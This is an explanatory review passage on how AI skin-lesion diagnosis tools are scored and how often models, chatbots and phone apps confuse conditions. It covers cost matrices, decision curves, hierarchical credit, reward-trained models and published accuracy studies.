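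If missing a melanoma is considered as bad as 19 needless biopsies, both the algorithm's cut-off and the dermatologists' decisions are better than biopsying everything. At 50, only the algorithm's cut-off is better, and at 100 neither is. The four melanomas that the dermatologists would not have biopsied were all invasive, although about half of the melanomas in the study had not yet grown below the outer layer of skin. A matrix with a single row for melanoma gives the same penalty for missing an invasive melanoma as for missing a non-invasive one.

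A low threshold also creates work. At the algorithm's cut-off, about six in ten of the lesions that weren't melanoma tested positive, and *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* warns of a substantial workload if clinics biopsied every lesion that tested positive. The doctors in this study had already planned to biopsy those lesions, but following the same rule for lesions that nobody had found suspicious would add biopsies.

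People reveal their own ratio when they say how much risk they would accept. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20 percent or more, but not if it were lower. He considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The paper uses the threshold, *t*, to score a test on *n* patients:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

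Researchers can calculate this for every threshold in a reasonable range and plot the results as a decision curve. Readers can look up the result for their own threshold, without everyone having to agree on how harmful each error is.

Developers who do pick single numbers can end up with penalties that don't match the harm. *CS-AF* (Zhuang, Chen and Chang, 2020) ranked eight kinds of lesion from the most severe (melanoma, 1) to the least (benign keratosis, 8). It divided the rank of the suggested condition by the rank of the true one, then squared the result to get the penalty for the error. Before a final rescaling, the penalty for calling a melanoma a benign keratosis was 64, while the penalty for calling it a mole (rank 4) was 16, although either answer could send the patient home. Calling a mole a benign keratosis had a penalty of 4, although doctors leave both alone.

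Zhuang and colleagues offered the matrix as an example and invited others to substitute their own. They also tested a reversed version that treated benign keratosis as the most serious condition and melanoma as the least. The original matrix gave higher sensitivity for the cancers, while the reversed one gave the highest accuracy of all the methods they compared.

Errors can also be scored by price. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) assigns a cost to each of seven kinds of lesion, based on what American doctors bill for the work-up when they suspect it, such as $75.15 for an office visit. This suits an insurer planning a budget, but the costs cover only looking for a disease and leave out the harm of missing it.

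Years of life lost are a measure closer to what patients care about. Garbe and colleagues' registry study estimated an average loss of about eight years when melanoma was misdiagnosed as benign. If one such error counts as much as 50 needless biopsies, each needless biopsy is as bad as losing about two months of life. Few patients would agree, which suggests that 50 is too low. But the patients in the study typically waited two years for the right diagnosis, and a melanoma that a tool misses today may be found sooner, so the loss may be smaller. A much higher ratio would also mean taking a biopsy from almost anyone with an unusual mole, which would make other patients wait longer.

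A patient can reasonably decide how to weigh a scar against a small risk of cancer, but cannot weigh the effect on a waiting list, which is a matter for the health service. Professional bodies have been reluctant to settle the question. The European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology declined to state a minimum accuracy for skin apps, citing the balance of risks and benefits, and *Performance of Commercial Dermatoscopic Systems That Incorporate Artificial Intelligence* likewise states that a fixed figure might do more harm than good. Even without an agreed ratio of harms, developers can publish a full table of which conditions their tool mistook for which, so that others can weigh the errors themselves.

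### Partial credit by disease family

Some researchers give a wrong answer partial credit if it is close to the correct one in a tree of diseases, instead of setting a penalty for each type of error. *H-DDx* (2025) does this for ranked lists of diagnoses. It converts each diagnosis to a code in ICD-10, an international classification of diseases, adds the broader categories above it, and measures how much the suggested set overlaps with the correct one.

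The result depends on how the tree is drawn. ICD-10 lists melanoma with the malignant tumours and moles with the benign ones, whereas a tree organised by cell type puts them side by side.

Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Skin-R1*, use a tree of the second kind to train a model that answers multiple-choice questions about skin images. For a common form of melanoma, the path runs from neoplasm (any tumour) to melanocytic (from pigment cells) to melanoma to superficial spreading melanoma. An answer anywhere on the path earns

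0.75 × (depth of the answer / length of the path)

"Melanoma" is the third of four steps, so it earns 0.75 × 3/4 = 0.5625. An answer off the path earns nothing. The model also states whether the lesion is benign, precancerous or malignant, and gets another 0.25 if that is correct.

SkinFlow's scheme accepts a broader name than the true diagnosis only if it still guides treatment, and rejects a different condition from the same family. Liu, Chen and colleagues count "dermatitis" and "skin cancer" as too broad, but accept a valid subclass of the true diagnosis, such as atopic dermatitis for eczema.

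The table applies both schemes to a superficial spreading melanoma. Its last column uses the 50-to-1 weighting and assumes that any diagnosis of cancer leads to a biopsy.

| Answer | Skin-R1 depth credit | SkinFlow mark | Cost if a clinic acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial spreading melanoma | 0.75 | True | 0 |
| Melanoma | 0.56 | True | 0 |
| Melanocytic | 0.375 | False | 0 or 50 |
| Skin cancer | 0 | False | 0 |
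| Basal cell carcinoma | 0 | False | 0 |
| Mole | 0 | False | 50 |

The answer "melanocytic" gets half of the full depth credit, even though it covers both moles and melanomas and so leaves open whether to discharge the patient or take a biopsy. The 0.25 credit for malignancy doesn't fully correct this. For a melanoma, a model scores 0.375 if it answers "melanocytic, benign" but 0.25 if it answers "basal cell carcinoma, malignant", although the first answer could send the patient home and the second would lead to a biopsy. A model also loses the same malignancy credit for calling a melanoma benign as for calling a mole malignant.

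Depth credit seems useful for training models, despite its faults as a measure of safety. When Liu, Ren and colleagues replaced it with all-or-nothing credit, accuracy fell from 72 to 64 percent on unfamiliar collections of images and barely changed on familiar ones. They judged the finished model by plain accuracy and left an analysis of errors by severity to future work.

SkinFlow's rules handle "melanocytic" better, but they score "skin cancer" no higher than "mole", although a patient told "skin cancer" would see a doctor quickly. They also count an answer as false if it confuses two common forms of eczema, even if both need the same cream. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the answers, so the line between "imprecise but useful" and "too broad" depends on how that model applied the rules.

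The larger problem, as noted earlier, is that the published totals count all failures the same way. On 1,000 images from a public collection, SkinFlow's first answer was acceptable 29 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-5.2, and at least one of its first six answers was acceptable 71 percent of the time. The first answers that failed could be mostly confusions within the eczema family or mostly missed cancers. The training reward also fails to separate errors by harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues write that they strictly penalise errors across the benign-malignant line, but a list containing only such errors earns zero, the same as an empty list.

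### Training a model on experts' costs

In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) trained a model to learn directly from the harm its errors do. They began with an ordinary neural network trained on the HAM10000 dataset and tested it on 1,511 other dermoscopy images. It recognised only 61.4 percent of the melanomas, though it did as well as above-average entries in an international competition on the same images.

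Three dermatologists then agreed on a reward table, which is a cost matrix with the signs reversed. It gave a reward or penalty for each pairing of true and suggested diagnosis, and the size depended on the type of cancer. A second, smaller network learned from this table by a method called deep Q-learning:

1. The small network receives the first network's seven probabilities, along with the image features behind them.
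2. For each of the seven possible diagnoses, it estimates a Q-value, the reward it can expect for giving that answer.
3. It usually picks the diagnosis with the highest Q-value, but sometimes picks at random so that it learns about other choices.
4. It looks up the reward for that choice in the dermatologists' table and adjusts its estimates.

After training, the network gives the answer with the highest expected reward. This is much the same as Elkan's rule, except that it learns the expected values from examples instead of calculating them from the probabilities.

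Sensitivity for melanoma rose from 61.4 to 79.5 percent, and for basal cell carcinoma from just under 80 to 87 percent. The first network had mistaken most of the newly caught melanomas for moles. Averaged over the seven conditions, accuracy rose slightly, from 77.8 to 79.2 percent. But the total number of wrong answers rose from 298 to 333, so the safer model would rank lower on plain accuracy, at 78 percent against 80.

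Barata and colleagues also tested whether the retrained model helped doctors. Working online, 89 dermatologists diagnosed images first without help and then with the probabilities from one of the two models. They also chose whether to dismiss the lesion, monitor it, treat it locally or cut it out.

| | No AI | Ordinary model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
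| Melanomas correctly named | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management chosen, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
| Best management chosen, melanomas | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

Without AI, the dermatologists chose to remove 70 percent of the melanomas but correctly named only 62 percent, so they were already choosing to remove some lesions that they thought were probably something else. Some of the improvement with AI may come from looking at the same image a second time, but that can't explain the difference between the two models, since the dermatologists took a second look with both. Melanomas made up 20 percent of the images, a far higher share than a doctor would see in a clinic.

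Retraining is a complicated way to account for the harm of errors, and applying a threshold to the ordinary model's probabilities might work as well. To compare the two, ten experts supplied both thresholds and rewards for three situations. In the simplest, the only options were to dismiss a lesion or cut it out. Following the most likely label removed 68.4 percent of the melanomas. Thresholds raised this to 85.4 percent and rewards to 82.5 percent, but the difference between thresholds and rewards could be due to chance.

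The next situation used all seven conditions and added the option of local treatment, which is the best choice for actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease. Thresholds worked best here, leading to the wrong management in 5.2 percent of the 307 malignant or precancerous lesions, compared with 13.4 percent for the reward-trained model and 21.8 percent for choosing the most likely label.

The result reversed in the last situation, the monitoring of 524 high-risk patients, most with many moles. Of their 7,375 lesions, 55 were melanomas, all at a very early stage.

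| Method | Melanomas removed, of 55 | Patients who lose more than three benign lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest label | 5 | 2 |
| Experts' median thresholds | 14 | 13 |
| Experts' lowest thresholds | 27 | 98 |
| Reward-trained model | 34 | 23 |

The reward-trained model would also have monitored 11 more of the melanomas, which the experts considered acceptable for such slow-growing lesions. But it would have put 3,045 benign lesions, about two in five, under monitoring.

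This last comparison somewhat favored the reward-trained model, which saw all of a patient's lesions together and could compare them, while the thresholds applied to one lesion at a time. The model had also trained on other patients from the same two Viennese clinics. Its better results may therefore come more from the extra information than from the rewards.

For a single suspicious spot, thresholds seem the better choice. They did at least as well as the reward-trained model, and if a clinic revises how harmful it considers each error, it only has to change a number instead of retraining the model. Barata and colleagues say that their method is not necessarily the best. All of their rewards and thresholds came from doctors, and they suggest that doctors and patients draw up future tables together.

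### What the likeliest label leaves out

Thresholds are useful only if the tool keeps its probabilities. In *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, Humpherys and Jones (2026) argue that medical AI should not report only its most likely label, even when that label is usually right. In their main example, a model gives a hypothetical patient with chest pain a 52 percent probability of acid reflux and an 18 percent probability of muscle pain. The other 30 percent is spread over a blocked heart artery, a clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta. Reflux carries a 0.1 percent risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. Weighting each condition's risk by its probability gives the patient an overall risk of 5.57 percent, more than 50 times as high. The aortic tear has a probability of only 4 percent but accounts for over a third of that overall risk.

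One mistake is to discard the probabilities of the less likely diagnoses. Showing the confidence next to the label doesn't solve this, because two growths can both come back as "seborrheic keratosis, 70 percent", with the other 30 percent on mole in one case and on melanoma in the other. If a missed melanoma is weighted at 50 to 1, the expected harm of discharge is 0 for the first patient and 15 for the second.

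The other mistake is to assume that the patient's risk is that of the condition named by the label. A true seborrheic keratosis is never a melanoma, but a growth labeled a seborrheic keratosis sometimes is. In the largest laboratory series mentioned earlier, 0.66 percent of growths with that label were melanomas. A developer can correct this mistake by reporting how often growths given each label turn out to be cancer, even if the tool shows no probabilities. But that rate is an average, so at a harm ratio of 50 to 1, a clinic that knew only the 0.66 percent figure would discharge everyone with that label, including the patient whose own probability of melanoma was 15 percent.

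Ranked lists keep more of the information, but they can leave out an unlikely but dangerous condition. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to seborrheic keratosis, 0.25 to mole, 0.15 to dermatofibroma and 0.05 to melanoma. A list of the top three contains only harmless conditions, although the expected harm is 2.5 for discharge and 0.95 for biopsy. If the software then rescales the three probabilities to add up to 1, the list no longer shows that any probability is missing. Humpherys and Jones recommend reporting how much probability the list leaves out.

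A diagnostic label alone is enough when every plausible alternative diagnosis would lead to the same action. To find out how often it isn't enough, Humpherys and Jones propose counting the cases in which the label and the full set of probabilities lead to different decisions. This requires no biopsies, so a developer could do it on any large set of photographs, but it doesn't show which decision was right.

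The argument's examples are all hypothetical, and none comes from dermatology. Weighting by probability works only if a condition carries about the same risk for every patient who has it, but the danger of melanoma depends heavily on its thickness. The probabilities also depend on where the model was developed. In an example from breast imaging, the probability of the more suspicious category for the same scan rises from 30 to 72 percent when that category makes up 40 percent of cases instead of 10 percent. A skin model developed in a specialist clinic could similarly overstate the chance of melanoma when used in general practice.

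It is also unclear whether doctors decide better when they see probabilities than when they see only a label. The dermatologists in Barata and colleagues' study made better choices when they saw all seven probabilities than they had without AI, but no group saw the label alone.

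## How often do models, chatbots and apps get the condition wrong?

In tests published in 2026, AI models named the wrong condition in 28 to 96 percent of cases. The lowest rate came from a specialist model tested on dermoscopy images, and the highest from a small general model tested on unusual cases from medical journals. Much of the difference comes from which cases the researchers chose and what they counted as a mistake. Few of the tests show which conditions the models confused, so readers usually can't tell how many of the errors would have harmed a patient.

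### Specialist models on difficult lesions

In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026), Julien Anriot and colleagues compared three models with 652 physicians at sorting 1,117 cases into nine diagnostic categories. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, each case came with at least one ordinary photograph, one dermoscopy image, and notes on the patient and the lesion's history. Unlike many earlier studies, the study deliberately included uncommon and awkward lesions and kept images of uneven quality.

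One of the models was an older convolutional network. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a foundation model, meaning its developers first trained it on a broad collection of images (more than two million, from 11 institutions) and then adapted it to particular tasks. One version used only the dermoscopy image, and the other also used the ordinary photographs and the notes.

| Reader or model | Correct category |
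|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of experience | 74.2% |
| Older convolutional network | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopy image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and notes | 66.3% |

The better version of PanDerm was wrong in about 28% of cases, compared with about 26% for the most experienced physicians, a small but statistically significant difference. The model did about as well as physicians with three to ten years of experience.

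Oddly, PanDerm did worse with more information. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) quotes Anriot's team, who suspect the photographs were the reason. PanDerm had learned from close-ups, while many of the test pictures showed the lesion from further away and in a busier scene.

PanDerm's developers had reported a better result in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), where the model beat clinicians at detecting early melanoma. Harder cases are a likelier explanation for the difference than bias against the model, because Yan, the first author of that paper, is also one of Anriot's co-authors. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a similar drop in a 2019 competition. The best algorithm's balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes) was 82.0 percent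 on familiar kinds of image but 58.8 percent on a collection closer to what clinicians see.

### Good at spotting cancer, worse at naming it

PanDerm looked much stronger when it only had to classify lesions as benign or malignant. The dermoscopy-only version correctly identified 94 percent of the benign lesions as benign and had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 65 percent and 0.65 for the physicians.

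With two classes, balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the model's sensitivity follows from the other two numbers:

sensitivity = 2 × 0.82 − 0.94 = 0.70

The highest-scoring model on this question therefore missed about three in ten cancers. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally, regardless of how much harm each kind of error causes.

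By the same arithmetic, the physicians' sensitivity was 65 percent, lower than the model's, yet Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports that physicians were more sensitive than the AI. The numbers may come from different calculations, since one of the study's other human scores is for a consensus of readers. In all the accounts, the most experienced physicians had the highest sensitivity, but the size of their lead is unclear.

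PanDerm ranked lesions well. Given one malignant and one benign lesion picked at random, it would give the malignant one the higher score 91 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the physicians' consensus. A lower cut-off might therefore have caught some of the missed cancers, but with more false alarms.

A model can separate benign from malignant lesions well and still name many of them wrongly, because the benign-or-malignant score doesn't count mix-ups within either group, such as a mole labelled as a seborrheic keratosis. For a rough estimate, suppose a third of the cases were malignant and each lesion was classed as benign or malignant according to the category the model chose. Missing 30 percent of the cancers and wrongly flagging 6 percent of the other lesions would put 14 lesions per 100 in the wrong group. PanDerm chose the wrong category in 28 cases per 100, so the remaining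 14 errors would be mix-ups within one group. Many of those would change little for the patient, although labelling a melanoma as basal cell carcinoma could delay surgery.

The true split could be quite different. None of the three news accounts of the study includes a confusion table, which would show how often the model gave each wrong answer for each condition. The one clue they contain is that many of the cancers that both versions of PanDerm missed were on acral skin (the hands and feet). This may be because public training collections contain few acral melanomas. Doctors in the German registry study also missed many melanomas at these sites.

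Most of the readers were French and most of the patients had European ancestry, so the results say little about darker skin.

### Melanoma against everything else

Anriot's physicians and models worked from stored cases. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues limited their meta-analysis to prospective studies, which collect and assess new patient data during the study. Each of the 11 studies included at least 20 melanomas confirmed by biopsy.

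| | Dermatologists | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Studies reporting results | 9 | 5 |
| Average sensitivity for melanoma | 78.6% | 80.9% |
| Lowest and highest sensitivity | 41.8% to 96.6% | 16.4% to 100% |
| Average specificity | 75.3% | 75.6% |
| Lowest and highest specificity | 29.3% to 97.0% | 37.4% to 98.3% |

The averages for dermatologists and AI tools are almost identical, but they mean little because AI tools missed five in six melanomas in one set of results and none in another. The dermatologists and the AI tools also mostly judged different lesions.

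In the three studies that directly compared AI with dermatologists, the AI had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity. In a trial by Menzies and colleagues, an algorithm caught 51 percent of the melanomas and dermatologists caught 62 percent, but the dermatologists wrongly flagged many more of the other lesions. In a study by MacLellan and colleagues, specificity was 29 percent for the dermatologists and at least 75 percent for the AI. That comparison is unfair to the dermatologists because the researchers counted a decision to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma, and dermatologists often remove a lesion just to be sure.

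*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a test at eight German university hospitals in which an open-source algorithm was more sensitive but less specific than the dermatologists. The balance between sensitivity and specificity depends largely on where the developers set the cut-off, so AI is not inherently less cautious than a dermatologist.

Only one of the 11 studies reported how accurate dermatologists were when they worked with AI. Their sensitivity was 92 percent with AI and 84 percent without it, and their specificity was 84 and 72 percent respectively. That study included just 38 melanomas, so there is little evidence on dermatologists working with AI, which is probably how most clinics would use these tools.

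Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in two respects. In nine of the studies, researchers had preselected lesions that were pigmented or already considered suspicious. This leaves out many of the harmless growths common in a normal clinic, and the reviewers think it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

The other problem is that nine studies sorted every lesion into melanoma or not melanoma, which is directly relevant to confusion between conditions. The table shows how some common errors count under this scoring method and two alternatives.

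| True condition | Suggested condition | Melanoma or not | Malignant or benign | Exact name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | Mole | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Melanoma | Basal cell carcinoma | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Basal cell carcinoma | Mole | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mole | Seborrheic keratosis | Correct | Correct | Wrong |

Under the melanoma-or-not rule, a tool that mistakes a basal cell carcinoma for a mole is scored as correct, because neither is a melanoma. Mistaking a melanoma for a basal cell carcinoma counts the same as mistaking it for a mole, although the patient would be sent home only if it were called a mole. In two of the studies, including the Menzies trial, the answer had to be one of seven conditions, but the meta-analysis used only their results for melanoma, so it cannot show which conditions the tools confused.

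### The price of a high-sensitivity threshold

In the PROVE-AI study described earlier, Marchetti and colleagues set the algorithm's cut-off in advance to target 95 percent sensitivity. The algorithm achieved 96.8 percent sensitivity and 37.4 percent specificity.

At that cut-off the algorithm flagged 410 lesions, of which 92 were melanomas, a positive predictive value of 22 percent. That is three or four false alarms for each melanoma found, which many doctors would accept. But melanomas made up 16 percent of the lesions in the study. If they made up 1 percent, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 64 false alarms for each melanoma found.

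The false-positive rate would probably be lower in general practice, because PROVE-AI included only lesions that dermatologists had already decided to biopsy. Since they had chosen to biopsy every lesion in the set, their own specificity on it was zero. Easier lesions would raise the algorithm's specificity, but these data don't show by how much. They also don't show how the algorithm would perform on darker skin, since 96 percent of the participants were White.

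Doctors make the same trade-off, often unintentionally. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 100 studies on diagnosing melanoma with dermoscopy.

| Doctors | Melanomas missed, per 100 | False alarms, per 100 other lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced dermatologists | 14 | 19 |
| Inexperienced dermatologists | 22 | 31 |
| Primary care physicians | 51 | 9 |

The PROVE-AI algorithm missed 3 of every 100 melanomas and raised false alarms on 63 of every 100 other lesions. Primary care physicians miss half of the melanomas but rarely raise a false alarm. A tool with a low cut-off would therefore change their work much more than a dermatologist's.

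PROVE-AI does not measure confusion between named conditions, because its algorithm gives a single score for melanoma. A false alarm might be a mole, a seborrheic keratosis or another cancer, and the score does not distinguish between them.

### Chatbots and patients' own photographs

Most people who consult a chatbot have only a phone photograph to show it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three general models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini, on such photographs. They came from SCIN, a public collection of 5,033 cases that researchers gathered in 2023 by advertising to people searching the web. Up to three dermatologists reviewed each case, and each ranked up to three diagnoses.

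There is no biopsy result to mark the answers against, and the dermatologists often disagreed. Dolphin and Knowles dealt with this by a leave-one-out comparison, which measures whether a model agrees with dermatologists as well as another dermatologist does:

1. Set aside one of the three dermatologists.
2. Combine the lists of the other two into a reference, giving each first choice a weight of 1, each second choice 1/2 and each third choice 1/3.
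3. Check the list of the dermatologist set aside against this reference.
4. Check the model's list in the same way, allowing it only as many diagnoses as that dermatologist gave.
5. Repeat with each of the other dermatologists set aside in turn.

With 78 cases, this gives 234 comparisons. The table shows how often each list agreed with the reference when the models were given only the photographs.

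| Measure of agreement | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis listed by at least one of the other two | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First diagnosis listed by at least one of the other two | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis listed by both of the other two | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First diagnosis same as the pair's top choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

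Gemini matched a dermatologist on the two strictest measures and trailed on the looser ones. Its lead of half a percentage point in the last row is about one comparison out of 234. The strict measures may also make the models look better than they are. When the two reference dermatologists have no diagnosis in common, every list scores zero on a measure that requires a match with both, which narrows the gap in scores between good and bad answers.

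A dermatologist's first choice matched the top choice of two colleagues in fewer than three cases in ten. Disagreement doesn't prove that the dermatologist was wrong, but agreement this low makes "as good as a dermatologist" a modest standard for photographs like these.

Details such as age, symptoms and how long the problem had lasted did not reliably help. Claude's agreement rose on all four measures, by up to 7 percentage points, while Gemini's fell by about 4 points on each. GPT-4o-mini's rose on three and fell on one.

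The scoring gives no credit for near misses, so it doesn't distinguish harmless confusions from dangerous ones. Dolphin and Knowles matched each answer to one of SCIN's 370 labels, which include separate labels for fungal infection of the trunk, groin and feet. A model that recognised the infection but picked the wrong part of the body got the same score as one that answered eczema, even though only the second answer could lead to the wrong cream. About a tenth of Claude's answers were too specific to fit any label, which the researchers estimate lowered its score by about 5 points on the strictest measure.

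### Confidence ratings that barely change

Dolphin and Knowles also asked the models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and could use 318 cases for this part. When Gemini rated its confidence 5, its diagnosis matched one listed by at least one of the three dermatologists 67 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

The models' confidence ratings hardly varied from case to case. This is a worse problem than overconfidence alone, which could be corrected fairly easily by reading a 5 as a 3. The models' average confidence in their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, and most ratings were close to that. The ratings were also almost unrelated to how sure the dermatologists were about the same case. The correlation was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

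A clinic that sent patients to a dermatologist whenever the chatbot's confidence was below 4 would refer few patients, and they would not be the ones whose rashes had puzzled the dermatologists. Dolphin and Knowles conclude that nobody should use such ratings to decide which cases need a human. Diagnoses with higher ratings did match the dermatologists' lists more often, but much of that may be because the models gave lower ratings to their second and third choices.

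### How far the chatbot results reach

The sample of 78 cases is small and harder than average. The public version of SCIN runs the three dermatologists' answers together without marking who gave which, so Dolphin and Knowles had to separate them using the confidence ratings. Each dermatologist's answers are listed in descending order of confidence, so a rise in the ratings means that a new dermatologist's answers have begun. This worked for only 78 of the 318 cases, and on those the dermatologists were less sure and named more conditions than usual. The models and the dermatologists would probably all agree more often on an average case.

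The models were also cheap. Gemini, the best of the three, cost less than half a cent per case, and Dolphin and Knowles left out the same companies' flagship models because of the expense. The results are therefore closer to a minimum for chatbots than to the best they can do. But better general ability doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis. GPT-5.2 is more advanced than GPT-4o-mini, and its first answer was acceptable for only 18 percent of images in the SkinFlow tests described earlier. The two studies used different cases and marking rules, so their results can't be used to measure how much newer models have improved.

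### Unusual cases from medical journals

*Mind the Rarities* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DermCase, a much harder test built from 6,354 published case reports and covering 2,101 conditions. Each question gives the patient's history and test results but doesn't describe the skin, so the model has to rely on the images for that. In some cases, these include microscope pictures of tissue. The model then names the disease in its own words.

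The best of 22 models, MedGemma-27B, was right 26.1 percent of the time. Most scored between 10 and 20 percent, and the weakest scored 4 percent. Anyone can download these models, and the test included none of the leading commercial chatbots.

A smaller MedGemma model scored 71.8 percent on a test of common conditions but 13 percent on DermCase. Liu, Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the rarity of the diseases. That is probably only part of the reason, because the easier test had 79 possible answers and DermCase has no fixed list. The diseases are also not all rare. The two most frequent diagnoses in DermCase, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, are common cancers, although journals tend to publish cases of them only when something about the case is unusual.

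Training MedGemma-27B on 5,154 of the reports raised its accuracy on a separate group of 771 by about half, but that would still leave it wrong more often than right.

DermCase also tests the differential diagnosis, and this test does give credit for close answers. A second AI model scores how similar two disease names are, and pairs above a set score count as a match. MedGemma-27B's lists covered about 61 percent of the alternatives in the reference lists, so it often considered the right group of diseases even when its final answer was wrong. The similarity scores are only a rough guide, though, because their correlation with three dermatologists' ratings of the same pairs was just 0.35.

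To find where the reasoning went wrong, the researchers took 50 failed cases from each model, 1,100 in all, and used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to compare the written reasoning with a reference. It marked 5,634 errors, about five per case.

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Misreading the image | 26.9% |
| Contradictory logic | 18.5% |
| Wrong medical facts | 18.3% |
| Missing steps in the reasoning | 17.2% |
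| Wrong account of how the disease arises | 13.1% |
| Everything else | 6.0% |

Misreading the image is the largest category of error, but almost three quarters of the errors came after that step or had nothing to do with the image. Better vision alone would not fix these models. Weak models contributed as many cases as strong ones, so the mix of errors might look different for MedGemma-27B alone. A language model also did the marking, and the explanation a model writes may not reflect how it reached its answer.

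The table groups errors by the kind of reasoning that failed and doesn't record which disease the model named instead of the correct one. An error counted as a misread image could be a melanoma called a mole or one harmless rash mistaken for another.

### Consumer apps

Phone apps that promise to check a spot for cancer did badly in a study led by Murad Alam of Northwestern University and published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in December 2026. The researchers tested ten apps available in April 2026, according to *Приложения с искусственным интеллектом плохо распознали рак кожи* (Гоменюк, 2026), a report in the Russian science magazine N + 1. They used two photographs from each of 193 patients, all of whom had at least one lesion with a confirmed diagnosis.

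| | Worst app | Best app |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancers and precancerous lesions | 42.2% | 96.4% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Sensitivity for melanoma | 0% | 100% |

Two apps had a sensitivity of at least 90 percent and another had a specificity of about 80 percent, but no app had both.

A specificity of zero means that the app flagged every harmless lesion, so a warning from it is not evidence of cancer. The two apps that caught all the melanomas were not much better, with a specificity of 15 percent or less. A program that answered "cancer" to every photograph would also have caught all the melanomas. Angela Lamb, a dermatologist who was not involved in the research, pointed out in ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) that one app missed all 20 melanomas.

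Twenty melanomas are too few for a precise estimate. An app that misses one melanoma in seven in the long run would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of catching all 20 in a test like this, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that miss rate. Chance is a much less plausible explanation when an app misses all 20.

Neither report describes which conditions the apps mistook the missed melanomas for, or which harmless growths they wrongly flagged. An app whose false alarms are mostly inflamed seborrheic keratoses, which doctors can also misdiagnose, would be more useful than one whose false alarms are mostly freckles, but the two could have the same specificity.

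Dermatologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York also found poor results in 2022, when they tested every app they could find for identifying melanoma. The average accuracy was 59 percent, according to the hospital's article *A Warning Against Using Phone Apps To Detect Skin Cancer*. The earlier and later studies used different measures, so they don't show whether apps have improved.

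If 1 in 100 of the spots people photograph at home were cancer, even an app with the best specificity in Alam's study would raise about 20 false alarms for every cancer present.

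## Why do models confuse conditions that look alike?

A model can mistake ringworm for eczema because the photograph shows nothing that separates them, because dermatologists disagreed about similar photographs in its training data, or because that data included very little ringworm. These causes need different remedies. For example, a larger training collection helps with rare conditions, but not when two diseases look the same in a photograph.

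### The image may not contain the answer

If two diseases can produce the same picture, a network cannot learn to tell those pictures apart, however much it is trained. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for such pictures in a public collection of dermoscopy images covering eight conditions. They trained each of five kinds of convolutional network five times, holding back a different fifth of the collection each time. Five networks, one of each kind, could therefore classify each image without having seen it during training.

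All five networks misclassified the same 823 images. To estimate how many shared errors would occur by chance, the researchers randomly shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times. After shuffling, all five networks' errors usually coincided on three images or fewer.

Networks with similar designs and the same training data can fail on the same images, so this result alone doesn't prove that the images themselves are the problem. The researchers therefore gave six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 of the hard images and 80 control images that every network had got right. The dermatologists could see details about the patient but not the recorded diagnosis.

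| | Control images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority diagnosis correct | 66.2% | 29.6% |
| Agreement with the recorded diagnosis (Cohen's kappa) | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement among the dermatologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Melanomas recognised | 90% | 53% |
| Basal cell carcinomas recognised | 63% | 0% |

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

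kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

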